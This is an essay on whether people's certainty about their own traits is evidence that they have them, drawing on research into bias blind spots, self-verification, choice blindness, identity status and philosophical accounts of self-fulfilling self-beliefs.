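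If this is right, the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems. The argument about invested beliefs can still hold, because it requires only that people often miss their own bias, whatever they think of other people. The same experiment supports that claim more directly, since it tested people for six biases as well as asking about them. For five of the six, there was no clear relationship between how biased people were on the test and how much less biased than others they thought they were. The exception was the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality in a person influence how we judge the rest of them. For this bias, people who saw a larger gap between themselves and others were in fact less biased.

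People can sometimes detect their own bias. Bollich and colleagues found that people had some idea of whether they saw themselves too favourably or too unfavourably. An umpire at a children's baseball game may know how hard it is to call his own son out, but he may also remember his effort to be fair and take it as proof that he succeeded.

### Feeling objective

Many people have a stake in believing that they are objective, and an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) suggested that this belief can do harm. Some participants first said how far they agreed with statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective". All participants then rated either a man or a woman for a job as manager of a cement factory. Men who had answered the questions first favoured the male applicant, and a second experiment traced the effect to those who held stereotyped views about men's and women's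 work. Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation was that when people feel objective, they trust whatever comes to mind, including their stereotypes.

In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014) tried a version about age with 1,590 people. Participants rated an applicant, aged either 31 or 54, for a job as marketing manager at a trendy company. Before rating the applicant, one group answered questions about how objective they were, and another answered mild questions about being biased, meant to make them more careful. The rest rated the applicant before answering any questions. The figures are average ratings on a six-point scale.

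| Questions before rating the applicant | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 |
|---|---|---|
| About being objective | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| About being biased | 4.18 | 3.97 |
| None | 4.00 | 4.07 |

Both sets of questions made people favour the younger applicant, so inviting people to admit to bias didn't make them fairer. Lindner and colleagues point out that 96% of people agreed that they were objective and only 47% agreed that they could be biased, so the second set may also have reinforced many people's sense of objectivity. This explanation isn't fully convincing, because nearly half did admit to some bias.

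*Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* (Morinaga, Urushidani et al., 2016) repeated the original factory experiment with 105 male students in Japan and found no significant effects. The sample was small, and most of the students were first-years with little experience of making such decisions, so this failure to replicate isn't decisive. But the large American study found only small differences. The evidence is too mixed to establish that feeling objective makes people more biased, though it does give some reason to doubt that the feeling is a sign of being objective.

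### Whether a biased origin matters

A self-belief isn't false just because the person has a stake in it. This is a common objection to the argument, but the argument doesn't claim otherwise. An honest woman who believes in her own honesty because she wants to is still honest. Similarly, if a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may well be at 20 degrees, but the reading gives nobody a reason to think so.

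In philosophy, a debunking argument attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that such explanations have any special power of their own. Someone may believe in evolution because her parents happened to send her to a good school, and learning this gives her no reason to stop. An explanation matters if it provides evidence that the process behind the belief was unreliable. For self-beliefs that people have a stake in, the experiments on memory, checking and definitions provide that evidence. Without them, "you only believe that because you want to" would give little reason to doubt the belief.

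Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures, in *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015), explain that a wish is a more worrying cause of belief than an accident of schooling because it pushes a person towards a particular conclusion. A wish can affect both which evidence they gather and how they assess it, so their evidence may look good because they wanted the conclusion to be true.

David Christensen has written about how a person should respond to this kind of discovery, which is an example of higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well one has judged other evidence. In one of his examples, a hospital doctor makes a diagnosis and then learns that she has been awake for 36 hours. She should become less confident even if her reasoning was perfect, and rechecking the case won't solve the problem, because she would be doing it with the same tired mind. Nora is in a similar position when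 she learns how wishes affect memory. She can go over her conversations again, but her wish to be a good listener may again determine which ones come to mind.

Researchers can measure how many more mistakes tired doctors make, but nobody can tell Nora how far her wish has affected her opinion of herself. If she corrects for it by guesswork, she may correct too much. Some philosophers reject Christensen's conclusion and hold that a person who has assessed the evidence correctly may keep believing what it supports. This wouldn't help Nora much, because she can't tell by reflection whether she has assessed the evidence correctly.

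Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, so a person can be biased without feeling anything unusual. Kelly also argues that biased people can have knowledge. Suppose a father was at home with his son throughout the night of a burglary. He knows that his son is innocent, even though he would have been just as sure, whatever the evidence, if the boy had done it. A police officer can learn almost nothing from the father's certainty, but a great deal from the fact that the two were together. Nora may likewise have evidence that is good enough for knowledge, perhaps because a dozen people with no reason to please her have said that she understood them. That evidence counts in full, and her conviction adds little to it.

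### When caring about a trait is a sign of having it

People who care about a trait often work at it. Someone who badly wants to play the violin well will practise more than someone who doesn't care, and so will usually play better. Someone who cares about fairness may notice unfairness that others miss, including in their own behaviour. In such cases, it would be a mistake to trust a person's belief about themselves less because they care.

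Caring about a trait and being sure you have it are separate pieces of evidence, so an onlooker can treat the first as a good sign and still discount the second. Suppose that half of all people are good listeners, but that among people who care about listening, the figure is 70%. Learning that Nora cares about listening then raises the probability that she is a good listener from 50% to 70%. Learning that she is also sure she is a good listener may hardly raise it further, because most poor listeners who care about listening will also be sure that they are good at it.

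How much caring about a trait helps a person judge it depends on what they do about it. A violinist hears wrong notes and has a teacher who points out the ones she misses, so practice improves both her playing and her judgment of it. A man who cares deeply about being fair to his employees may think about it for years without learning what they say about him in private, and so gain confidence but little information. Caring can also make people less willing to find out whether they are right. An aspiring novelist who keeps a manuscript in a drawer may care about it more than one who sends it to twenty publishers.

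### Whether the argument undermines too much

Almost everybody wants to be right, but that is different from wanting a particular answer to be right, so the argument doesn't discredit every belief a person has. Someone who thinks that Canberra is the capital of Australia would usually be just as happy if it were Perth. Kunda made the same distinction, and argued that wanting to be accurate leads people to use the reasoning methods they consider most appropriate. The discount applies when people prefer one answer and can reach it without anyone correcting them. Many of the beliefs people hold about themselves meet both conditions, unlike most of their beliefs about geography.

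The argument also applies to the people who accept it. "I am the kind of person who sees my own biases" is flattering, vague and hard to check, so there is good reason to discount it. Researchers have a stake in their theories too, but other people can test their work and publish the results. Such tests have raised doubts about both the introspection account of the blind spot and the experiment on feeling objective. The evidence for the argument therefore doesn't depend on how sure anyone feels about it, whereas Nora's opinion of her listening may depend on little besides how sure she feels.

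This argument most easily goes wrong when people use it only against others. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne examines the habit of dismissing people who disagree as biased, and asks how often this entitles someone to keep their own view. The dismissal works only if the other person is *more* biased, and the studies of students and athletes suggest that each side will be convinced the other is. Suppose Nora attributes her sister's complaint about her listening to an old grudge. She may be right about the grudge, but she also has a motive for believing in it, and her sister might dismiss Nora's view as biased too.

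### What happens when the stake changes

If a stake distorts people's judgement, adding one should make them less accurate and removing one should make them more accurate. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) added a stake in a self-belief. They gave 288 people a difficult reasoning test and told half of them that they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, all the participants privately estimated how well they had done. Those who expected to persuade others were more overconfident than the rest.

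An earlier experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues varied when people acquired a stake. Pairs of students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, and each could earn a bonus for correctly predicting what a judge would award. When they learned their roles before reading about the case, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they read about the case first, the gap was only about $7,000, and far more of the pairs settled. Both groups had the same stake when they made their predictions, so most of the bias seems to have arisen while they were reading. People who consider evidence about their own character know from the start that it is about them, so they always have a stake while reading it.

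Others have proposed having fewer stakes to begin with. The best-known version of this proposal is *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), by the programmer and essayist Paul Graham. Graham thought that arguments about politics and religion tend to be unproductive because people treat their positions on these subjects as part of who they are. He recommended letting as few things as possible into one's identity, since "the more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you".

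Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk's *Cached Selves*, posted the same year on the reasoning forum LessWrong, drew on research into people's wish to be consistent to describe how such attachments form. Someone who says something to be polite or to win an argument may later take the remark as a sign of what they believe and adjust other beliefs to fit. Salamon and Rayhawk suggested, among other things, making fewer remarks for such reasons.

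Neither essay tested its advice. The closest experiments concern self-affirmation, a method based on Claude Steele's theory that people mainly need to feel that they are good and capable overall. According to the theory, someone just reminded of one source of self-respect can more easily accept being wrong about something else. Participants usually spend about ten minutes writing about a value that matters to them, such as friendship, but is unrelated to the subject at hand.

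Early results were encouraging. In experiments published in 2000, Cohen, Aronson and Steele showed people evidence against their views on capital punishment, and those who had first done an affirmation exercise were more persuaded by it. The exercise might only have made them more gullible, but in 2004 Correll, Spencer and Zanna found that affirmed students were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones on an issue they cared about, which suggests that their judgement had improved.

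Later evidence is weaker. Epton and colleagues (2015) combined 144 experimental tests in which people received information about threats to their health. Affirmation made people slightly more willing to accept the information, by 0.17 of a standard deviation, and had a somewhat larger effect on their later behaviour, at 0.32. Several research teams pooled their results on political beliefs in Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2022). The teams had used different exercises and measured different things, including factual beliefs and hostility to the other party, but they consistently found little effect. In trials in schools in Madison, Wisconsin, a similar exercise intended to raise pupils' grades had a modest benefit in one year group and none in the next.

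Self-affirmation is also an imperfect test of Graham's advice. It leaves the threatened belief in place and strengthens a different part of the person's identity, so someone who writes about being a loyal friend finishes with at least as many labels as before. A direct test would have to randomly assign people to hold fewer identity beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that. Most of the affirmation experiments also concern opinions about health and politics, so they don't show whether a person who felt less need to be a good listener would judge her own listening more accurately.

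## Being certain and being stable

A person can be certain about who they are for years and still be wrong. People take this certainty as a sign that the belief will last, that the person behaves consistently, and that the belief is true. Nora, for example, has been sure for fifteen years that she is a good listener. She could keep that belief while her listening got worse. She could also listen equally badly every week for fifteen years, in which case her belief and her behaviour would both be stable, but the belief would be false.

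### A scale that reads two kilograms too heavy

Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable, but a man who weighs 70 kilograms will see 72 every morning. From a month of identical readings he can tell that the scale is consistent and that his weight hasn't changed. He can't learn his true weight from more readings on the same scale, so he needs a different one.

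If everyone in a room used the same scale with a constant error like this, the readings would still rank them correctly by weight. Self-beliefs are more like readings from separate scales, where one person's reads eight kilograms too heavy and another's three too light. Each scale could be consistent for years, and the readings would still put people in the wrong order.

Reliability matters for accuracy, since a belief that changes every week can't be a good guide to a stable trait. In the standard theory of psychological tests, a measure's correlation with the thing it measures can't be higher than the square root of its reliability. This is only an upper limit, so a reliable measure may still not be accurate at all.

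### How long certain self-beliefs last

People tend to keep the self-beliefs they are surest of. In his fourth study, Pelham had people rate themselves in areas such as academic work and athletics, and again ten weeks later. DeMarree and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.91 for the self-belief each person was most certain of, and at 0.66 for the one they were least certain of.

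Importance predicted stability only for people's positive views of themselves. This makes sense if importance reflects what people want. Someone who cares about being good at maths has a reason to keep believing that they are good at it, or to stop believing that they are bad at it.

If these correlations measure reliability, the highest possible correlation with the truth is about 0.95 for the most certain beliefs and 0.81 for the least certain. Both limits are far above 0.29, the average correlation Zell and Krizan found for abilities, so fluctuation in people's beliefs is not the main reason they misjudge themselves. If the most and least certain beliefs differed only in how much they fluctuate, the extra stability would raise a correlation with the truth from 0.25 to about 0.29.

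DeMarree and Petty found a similar pattern for self-esteem, which they measured twice, about six weeks apart. The more certain people were of their opinion of themselves, the more closely their two sets of answers matched, even after the researchers controlled for self-concept clarity. Most of the evidence suggests that self-beliefs last longer when people are certain of them, though not every study has found this.

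### How certainty preserves itself

People help keep their beliefs about themselves stable. William Swann calls this self-verification in *Identity Negotiation* (1987). People want others to see them as they see themselves, and they act and think in ways that bring this about. Swann argues that they do this because a settled view of oneself makes life more predictable. Someone who knows they are bad at public speaking, for example, knows which invitations to turn down.

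People can keep their views of themselves stable partly through how they act toward others. Swann and Hill had students play a game with an actor, who told them during a break that they seemed either dominant or submissive. Students who agreed with the description mostly accepted it. When it contradicted their view of themselves, students who thought they were dominant became especially dominant, and those who thought they were submissive became especially submissive.

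People also pay more attention to information when they expect it to confirm what they think of themselves. Swann and Read gave people who considered themselves either likable or dislikable statements that another person had supposedly made about them. The statements were vague enough to fit anyone. Those who thought themselves likable spent longer reading when they expected praise, and those who thought themselves dislikable spent longer when they expected criticism.

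Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, tested how this fits with people's liking for good news. In their study, 43 women rated themselves on five attributes, such as intelligence, sport and social skills. The researchers falsely told each woman that a computer was analysing her personality, and let her choose two of six questions about each attribute for it to answer. Three of the six invited praise and three invited criticism. The women preferred to hear about their best attribute rather than their worst. But on average, 1.25 of the two questions they chose about their worst attribute invited criticism, compared with 0.70 for their best.

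Self-verification is strongest for beliefs that people hold firmly, including unflattering ones. Swann (1997) notes that people with clinical depression are more likely than others to seek negative evaluations. This complicates the argument that people who admit to a fault are probably right because nobody would want to believe they had one. People who don't want to be dull or unlovable may still collect evidence that they are, because they already believe it.

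In their experiment on introverts and extraverts, Swann and Ely gave interviewers a false expectation about the person they would interview. The interviewers then invited answers that didn't fit the person's view of themselves. People who were unsure of that view tended to go along, provided the interviewer was confident. Those who were certain resisted, and the interviewers eventually changed their minds.

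Swann, Pelham and Chidester found much the same with leading questions. Suppose an interviewer asks Nora, "Why do you find other people's problems so boring?" The question might lead her to describe herself as a worse listener if she were unsure about her listening, but probably not if she were certain. The researchers also asked questions that exaggerated what people already believed, the equivalent of "Why are you always the best listener in the room?" After these, people who were certain changed their self-descriptions more than people who were unsure, but in the opposite direction to what the questions implied. They seem to have been resisting the interviewer, even when that meant changing how they described themselves.

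Certainty may also make people less curious. Stapel and Tesser used fake personality test results to make some people more certain of their personalities, and those people were then less interested in comparing themselves with others. People judge traits by comparison, so this would deprive them of some of the information they most need. But the finding needs independent confirmation, because Diederik Stapel committed fraud in 55 publications, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). Investigators examined the paper with Tesser and did not list it as fraudulent, which is only weak support for its finding.

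None of these processes requires the belief to be true. People who thought themselves likable and people who thought themselves dislikable protected their opinions in the same ways. If Nora is certain that she listens well, she will tend to seek out friends who agree, remember their thanks and argue with her sister, whether or not her sister is right.

A belief's survival can still be evidence for it if false beliefs of the same kind tend not to survive. Suppose that 95% of true beliefs last ten years. If people are corrected often and honestly, perhaps only 20% of false beliefs last that long, so lasting ten years has a likelihood ratio of almost 5 in favor of the belief. If correction is so rare that 90% of false beliefs last too, the ratio is 1.06. A woman who has lived in Lisbon for ten years and believed throughout that she speaks good Portuguese is in the first situation, while Nora's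 fifteen years put her much closer to the second.

### When certain people are shaken

Being sure of oneself in general doesn't always make a person hard to unsettle. *Some people think they know themselves well, but do they really?* (Jarrett, 2015) describes an experiment by Jean Guerrettaz and Robert Arkin with 91 students. The students filled in a questionnaire on self-concept clarity, listed ten traits in answer to "Who am I?", and picked the two most important. They then had to give either two or eight examples of times they had shown each of those two traits, before completing a measure of self-esteem.

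Students with high clarity found it harder to produce eight examples than two. Those who had to produce eight had lower self-esteem than those who had to produce two, and no higher self-esteem than students who had started with low clarity. Among the low-clarity students, the number of examples affected neither their self-esteem nor how hard they found the task. The likely explanation is that people who think they know themselves well expect examples to come easily and are disturbed when they don't.

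Jarrett suggests that people who are more modest about their self-knowledge may actually know themselves better. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody checked whether the students had the traits they listed. Clarity also goes with high self-esteem, so the high-clarity students had more to lose. The method also has a poor record. It comes from research in which people who were asked for many examples of a trait judged that they had less of it, because the examples were hard to find. Replication Index, a blog critical of much social psychology, reports that attempts to reproduce this effect with much larger samples failed. The study is therefore only weak evidence that certainty can be easily shaken.

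A longer line of research concerns people who are committed to an identity they have never questioned. In the 1960s the psychologist James Marcia interviewed students about their choice of occupation and their religious and political beliefs, to find out whether they had seriously considered alternatives and whether they had committed themselves. He used their answers to sort them into four "identity statuses".

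| | Committed | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
| Has explored alternatives, or is doing so | Achievement | Moratorium |
| Has not explored | Foreclosure | Diffusion |

A student with a foreclosed identity might be training as a doctor because both her parents are doctors, and have never imagined doing anything else. She may sound just as sure as a classmate who chose medicine after trying engineering and hating it, although only the classmate has compared medicine with an alternative.

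Marcia expected foreclosed students to be less stable than others. In the first study, published in 1966, false feedback affected their self-esteem no differently from that of the other groups, which Marcia blamed on an unreliable measure. In a second study a year later, their self-esteem changed more than that of students who had explored alternatives.

Meta-analyses don't show that foreclosed people are generally fragile. Ryeng, Kroger and Martinussen (2013) found that in studies that sorted people into the four groups, foreclosed people had about as much self-esteem as people with an achieved identity. In studies that instead scored everyone on each status, higher foreclosure scores went with lower self-esteem, so the result depends partly on the method. A companion meta-analysis found that foreclosed people were the most authoritarian of the four groups.

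Statuses are also only moderately stable. Kroger, Martinussen and Marcia (2010) combined studies that followed people through adolescence and early adulthood, and found that about half kept the same status. Around 36% moved towards achievement, and 15% moved away from it. Commitment without exploration can evidently be comfortable and, for some people, lasting. None of this research tested whether the student was right that medicine suited her, and she is in a poor position to judge because she has nothing to compare it with.

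### Failing to notice altered answers

Experiments on "choice blindness" test more directly how well people know their own opinions. In the first, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They objected to only 13% of these swaps. Later experiments used the same idea with moral and political opinions.

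For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate how far they agreed with twelve moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden from large-scale email monitoring now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When participants read out their answers and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own. Independent raters judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said.

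Participants had also rated how strong their moral opinions were in general, and those who claimed strong opinions were no more likely to notice a reversal. Thinking of yourself as a person of strong moral convictions is a belief about yourself, and on this test it did not predict how well people would recognise their own views. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their answer to the statement was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen the end of the scale. This result is hard to interpret because reversing an extreme answer also moves it further, which could make the change easier to notice.

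In the weeks before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly changed people's answers on issues such as petrol tax so that they added up to support for the other side (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and those who were certain of their political views corrected no more than the rest. Afterwards, 10% switched their intended vote from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting one to being undecided.

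Later studies measured how sure people were of a particular opinion or choice, rather than of their opinions in general. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) asked 118 people how confident they were about each of twelve political issues and how important each one was to them. Extreme answers clearly predicted that people would correct manipulated responses. Confidence may also have predicted correction, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the evidence for importance was weaker still.

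| What people judged | Altered answers they corrected or reported | Measure of conviction | Did it predict noticing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral statements (Hall and colleagues) | 47% | Strength of moral opinions in general | No |
| Election issues (Hall and colleagues) | 22% | Certainty of political views in general | No |
| Political issues (Strandberg and colleagues) | 58% | Confidence in that opinion | Unclear |

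The main challenge to these experiments is that people may notice a change and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues had people choose between photographs and swapped eight of their choices. In the first of two experiments, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. But when the researchers later showed them all the pairs, they picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Most of those who never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People were more likely to object to a swap when they had been confident in their choice.

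This is good evidence that choice blindness studies underestimate how much people notice, at least with pictures, but it is less clear how far it applies to the surveys. Grassi's team swapped half of the choices that people had to explain, which made the pattern much easier to spot than two altered statements on a form. In the moral survey, the experimenters also gave people several chances to say that they had noticed something odd, and few people who hadn't already spoken up did so. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that people who accepted altered answers had moved towards those answers when asked again a week later, which would be strange if they had silently rejected them.

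The effect on voting is less dependable. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran similar tests before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. The 56 people interviewed face to face missed most of the alterations, but none of them switched candidates. Online participants missed 55% of the alterations, and 5% of these participants changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a group whose answers were not altered. People were also less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they didn't ask to change the altered ones. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. Another possible explanation is that the alterations placed every answer near the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure even of answers they gave themselves.

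People who are sure of themselves resist leading questions but accept altered answers. They can push back against a leading question because it obviously comes from somebody else, but an altered answer looks like their own. If people work out what they think partly from what they have said and done, as the self-interpretation view holds, they have little reason to resist it. *Depolarizing American voters* offers this explanation for a similar result in the United States, where false feedback about survey answers made people see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to competing candidates. Certainty may protect a self-belief much better from other people than from a false record of one's own past.

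### Being steady while unsure

Perhaps people can be steady without being certain of who they are. The treasurer of a village club may be unsure whether she is an honest person. She still records every payment, because she thinks members should know where their money goes and because she has done it every Friday for years. Neither reason requires her to know how honest she is.

The election experiments offer some support for this. About half of the Swedish voters who weren't influenced by their altered scores cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Many people had failed to recognise their own opinions on particular issues, but their loyalties didn't change. However, "I am on the left" is an identity belief too, so these voters were still sure of something about themselves. They also gave their reasons afterwards, and people's explanations of their own choices are often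 guesses.

Habits are a clearer case of consistent behavior that doesn't require a theory of one's own character. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) had students record every hour what they were doing. Over a third of the actions were things they did almost every day, usually in the same place, and they were often thinking about something else at the time.

Swann's experiments count against the claim, since people who were unsure about themselves were easier to lead. But those people were unsure whether they were introverts or extraverts, and they were led only into seeming more introverted or extraverted in a short interview. The results don't show that the same people would have been easy to talk out of a principle. DeMarree's group also found that unsure people's questionnaire answers didn't predict their behaviour. This could be because they behaved inconsistently, or because they behaved consistently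 but described their behaviour badly. For example, a man who never gives his opinion in meetings is consistent, even if he doesn't know whether he is opinionated.

A proper test would follow people's behaviour for months and compare those who share a value but differ in how sure they are of living up to it. Until someone runs one, the claim is most convincing for situations where a person already has a routine. The treasurer's Friday habit gives her no guidance when a builder offers her a private discount in return for the club's roofing contract. If she refuses, it will be because she still cares about the members' money, and her opinion of her own honesty may have little to do with it.

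## Self-beliefs that people help to make true

A self-belief can affect what it describes. A woman who firmly believes she is a vegetarian will order the lentils, and her conviction helps to make the belief true. It would be odd to tell her to discount the belief because she wants it to be true. Some claims about oneself seem to be commitments more than reports, and doubting a commitment can be a way of giving it up.

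The most serious objection to discounting conviction is that people help to make some of their self-beliefs true. The philosophers Richard Moran, Victoria McGeer, David Velleman and Berislav Marušić have developed this objection, but they disagree about which self-beliefs people can make true and how.

### Making up one's mind

Moran starts from the transparency method, in which a person asked whether they believe something considers whether it is true. He thinks this does more than reveal a belief, because the person makes up their mind by weighing the reasons. They then declare a belief they have just formed or reaffirmed, and Moran calls this declaration an avowal. Intentions work in the same way. A woman asked whether she intends to leave her job thinks about whether to leave, rather than searching herself for an intention, and her answer settles whether she intends to.

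Moran imagines someone who can observe her own beliefs and desires with perfect accuracy but can't influence them. She would know her own mind only in the way a telepath knows a stranger's. Moran concludes that people's authority over their attitudes comes from being responsible for them. A person may not always know best what they think, but "it is his business what he thinks about something".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the obvious difficulty that controlling something is different from knowing about it. A man can be able to call his dog without knowing where it is, because knowing requires that his belief depend on where the dog is. Moran replies that people couldn't reason at all unless they were entitled to assume that their attitudes follow their reasons. Lucy O'Brien objects that this requires too much, since people can say what they believe without understanding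 how deliberation works.

Even if Moran is right, his account covers only attitudes that respond to reasons. A woman may come to value honesty by concluding that it matters, but that conclusion doesn't make her honest.

### Keeping one's word about oneself

In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2008), Victoria McGeer agrees that people help to create their own attitudes, but thinks that reaching a conclusion is often only the start. A woman who decides to forgive her brother still has to change how she feels and acts towards him before she has forgiven him. When she tells him "I've forgiven you", she commits herself to behaving accordingly. If she later makes a cold remark, she can apologise, explain it, or admit that she hasn't forgiven him after all.

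Moran would object to some of the ways she might do this work. He thinks that people who have to train or manipulate themselves into an attitude are passive towards it, as if they had inflicted it on themselves. McGeer defends such methods using the examples of two characters from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*.

Farebrother, a clergyman, loves Mary Garth but has pleaded with her on behalf of a younger man, Fred Vincy. When Fred goes back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. Instead he tells Fred about the temptation, partly because telling him will make it harder to give in. McGeer finds this admirable, even though Farebrother has to manage himself as he would someone he can't entirely trust.

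Bulstrode, a banker, has no such doubts. He is sure he is God's instrument, and he reasons easily from this to whatever he wants. He becomes a dealer in stolen goods, a liar and nearly a murderer without losing his sense of righteousness. His attitudes follow his reasoning smoothly, as Moran wants them to, but the reasoning serves a need to be important that he doesn't recognize in himself. McGeer thinks people who find it this easy to live by their own reasoning are often deceiving themselves.

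Characters in a novel can't show how common either pattern is, but they suggest that we can distinguish a commitment from a flattering belief by how the person responds to evidence of a lapse. Nora could be equally sure that she is a good listener in either case. If this is a commitment, her sister's complaint gives her a reason to listen better, but if it is only a belief she would like to keep, the complaint is something to explain away.

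People can also regulate themselves into behaving badly. McGeer mentions American soldiers at Abu Ghraib who tortured prisoners despite their revulsion. They may have treated that revulsion as a weakness to overcome, when it was a good reason to stop.

### Acting in character

In Velleman's version, people want to make sense of what they are doing, and they can do so by doing what they already expect of themselves. Someone who thinks of herself as punctual looks at the clock and leaves the party, partly because staying would puzzle her. Velleman distinguishes accepting a thought to reflect the truth from accepting it to create the truth. A man who decides to have an espresso accepts that he will have one, and then has one because he accepted it.

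This resembles Swann's theory of self-verification, which also assumes that people form views of themselves partly to guide their behaviour (Swann, 2005, *The self and identity negotiation*). On both accounts, people can act in line with the faults they see in themselves as well as the virtues. A man who thinks he has a terrible temper will find it easy to make sense of his shouting. His belief may be accurate partly because he holds it, and if so, he would be better off doubting it.

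### Believing that one will succeed

In *Middlemarch*, Farebrother keeps his resolution by taking his own weakness seriously. Berislav Marušić argues in *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012) that people who make a hard resolution should believe they will keep it. One of his examples is a smoker who decides to quit after reading that ex-smokers often needed eight to ten attempts. The smoker has no special reason to expect to do better. Believing "I won't smoke again" seems to go against the evidence, but someone who says "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail" doesn't seem to have decided seriously. Marriage vows raise the same problem for anyone who knows the divorce rate.

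Marušić responds that people can settle what they will do either by predicting it or by deciding it. The smoker's doctor can only predict, and should expect a relapse, but the smoker can decide, and so should judge the belief that they will quit by whether quitting is worth doing. This applies only to actions that are up to the person, which Marušić defines as actions they could fail at only if they stopped trying. Quitting smoking qualifies, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because an applicant can keep trying and still lose to better ones. The argument also can't justify believing in God, since God's existence isn't up to the believer.

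Marušić thinks that Velleman goes too far in calling such beliefs self-fulfilling. People who hold them only aim to make them true, and may fail, for example if the espresso machine breaks. The smoker should still use the statistics when working out how to quit. The smoker's only exemption is from having to conclude that they will probably fail.

A serious decision probably doesn't require even this much belief. Someone can resolve to quit and hope to succeed without being sure of it. Farebrother is serious, and he warns Fred because he isn't sure of himself. Stephen White defends this use of doubt in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*. A woman who knows that she usually says something cruel to her mother on the phone may do better not to call on Mother's Day, though she could call and be kind. But White also sees how people can abuse such predictions. A man who says that he will "probably"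 gamble away a windfall is treating his own choice as if it were out of his control. White therefore distinguishes coping responsibly with an expected failure from giving in to it.

Marušić's argument also does little to help onlookers predict who will quit. If every serious decision to quit comes with a belief in success, that belief can show that smokers are serious, but not whether they will succeed. A smoker who sincerely believed it at every attempt and quit on the eighth was wrong seven times.

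| | How the belief comes true | Which beliefs it covers | When the belief is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran | The person reaches a conclusion, and their attitude follows it | Beliefs, intentions and desires that respond to reasons | The person has made up their mind that way |
| McGeer | The person manages their conduct to fit what they have said | Attitudes people claim to have, including emotions | Their words and deeds fit together over time |
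| Velleman | The person does what they expect of themselves | Actions, and habits built from them | They do as they expected, partly because they expected it |
| Marušić | The person carries out a decision | Future actions that are up to the person | They do what they resolved to do |

Moran's account is the only one on which a claim can be fully accurate when someone makes it. On the others, its accuracy depends on what the person does later, so other people can check the claim.

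### How far conduct follows self-belief

*Personality Data*, from a W. W. Norton personality textbook, points out that what people attempt depends on what they think they can do. How much this matters for the objection depends on how strongly self-beliefs affect behavior.

In Swann and Ely's experiment on introverts and extraverts, people who were certain what they were like behaved that way whatever their interviewers expected. Swann explains that the more certain people are of a view of themselves, the more they rely on it to guide their behaviour. But the researchers only measured certainty and didn't create it, so it may not have caused the behaviour. Someone who has been quiet all her life has good reason to be sure she is an introvert, but she might have been just as quiet if she had never thought about it.

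An experiment with schoolchildren comes closer to isolating the effect of the belief. In Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), one class of ten- and eleven-year-olds repeatedly heard that they were tidy, and another heard that they ought to be. The first class dropped less litter, and the difference remained two weeks later. Velleman would expect this, although an experiment on a few classes can't rule out other differences between them.

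People may also act like the person they would like to be. In a thesis experiment, Kaufman told people who saw themselves as dominant or submissive that one of these traits was more desirable. An actor then told them that they seemed dominant or submissive. People changed both their behaviour and their view of themselves towards the trait they had been told was desirable, however they had seen themselves before. In a similar experiment by Swann and Hill, people had instead defended their existing view of themselves. Perhaps people act to confirm a self-belief until they have a good enough reason to prefer another.

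The largest body of evidence on moral conduct is Hertz and Krettenauer's 2016 meta-analysis of 111 studies of moral identity, which is how central being moral is to someone's sense of who they are. Moral identity had an average correlation of 0.22 with moral behaviour, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation. A person in the top half for moral identity would have a 57% chance of being in the top half for moral behaviour, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports. Moral identity predicted behaviour no better than other psychological measures.

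These studies mostly measured how much people cared about having a trait, rather than how sure they were that they had it. In a widely used questionnaire, people read a list of traits, such as caring, fair and honest, and report how important it is to them to be someone with those traits. The result therefore supports the idea that caring about a trait is a modest sign of having it, but it doesn't show that being sure of one's honesty makes anyone more honest.

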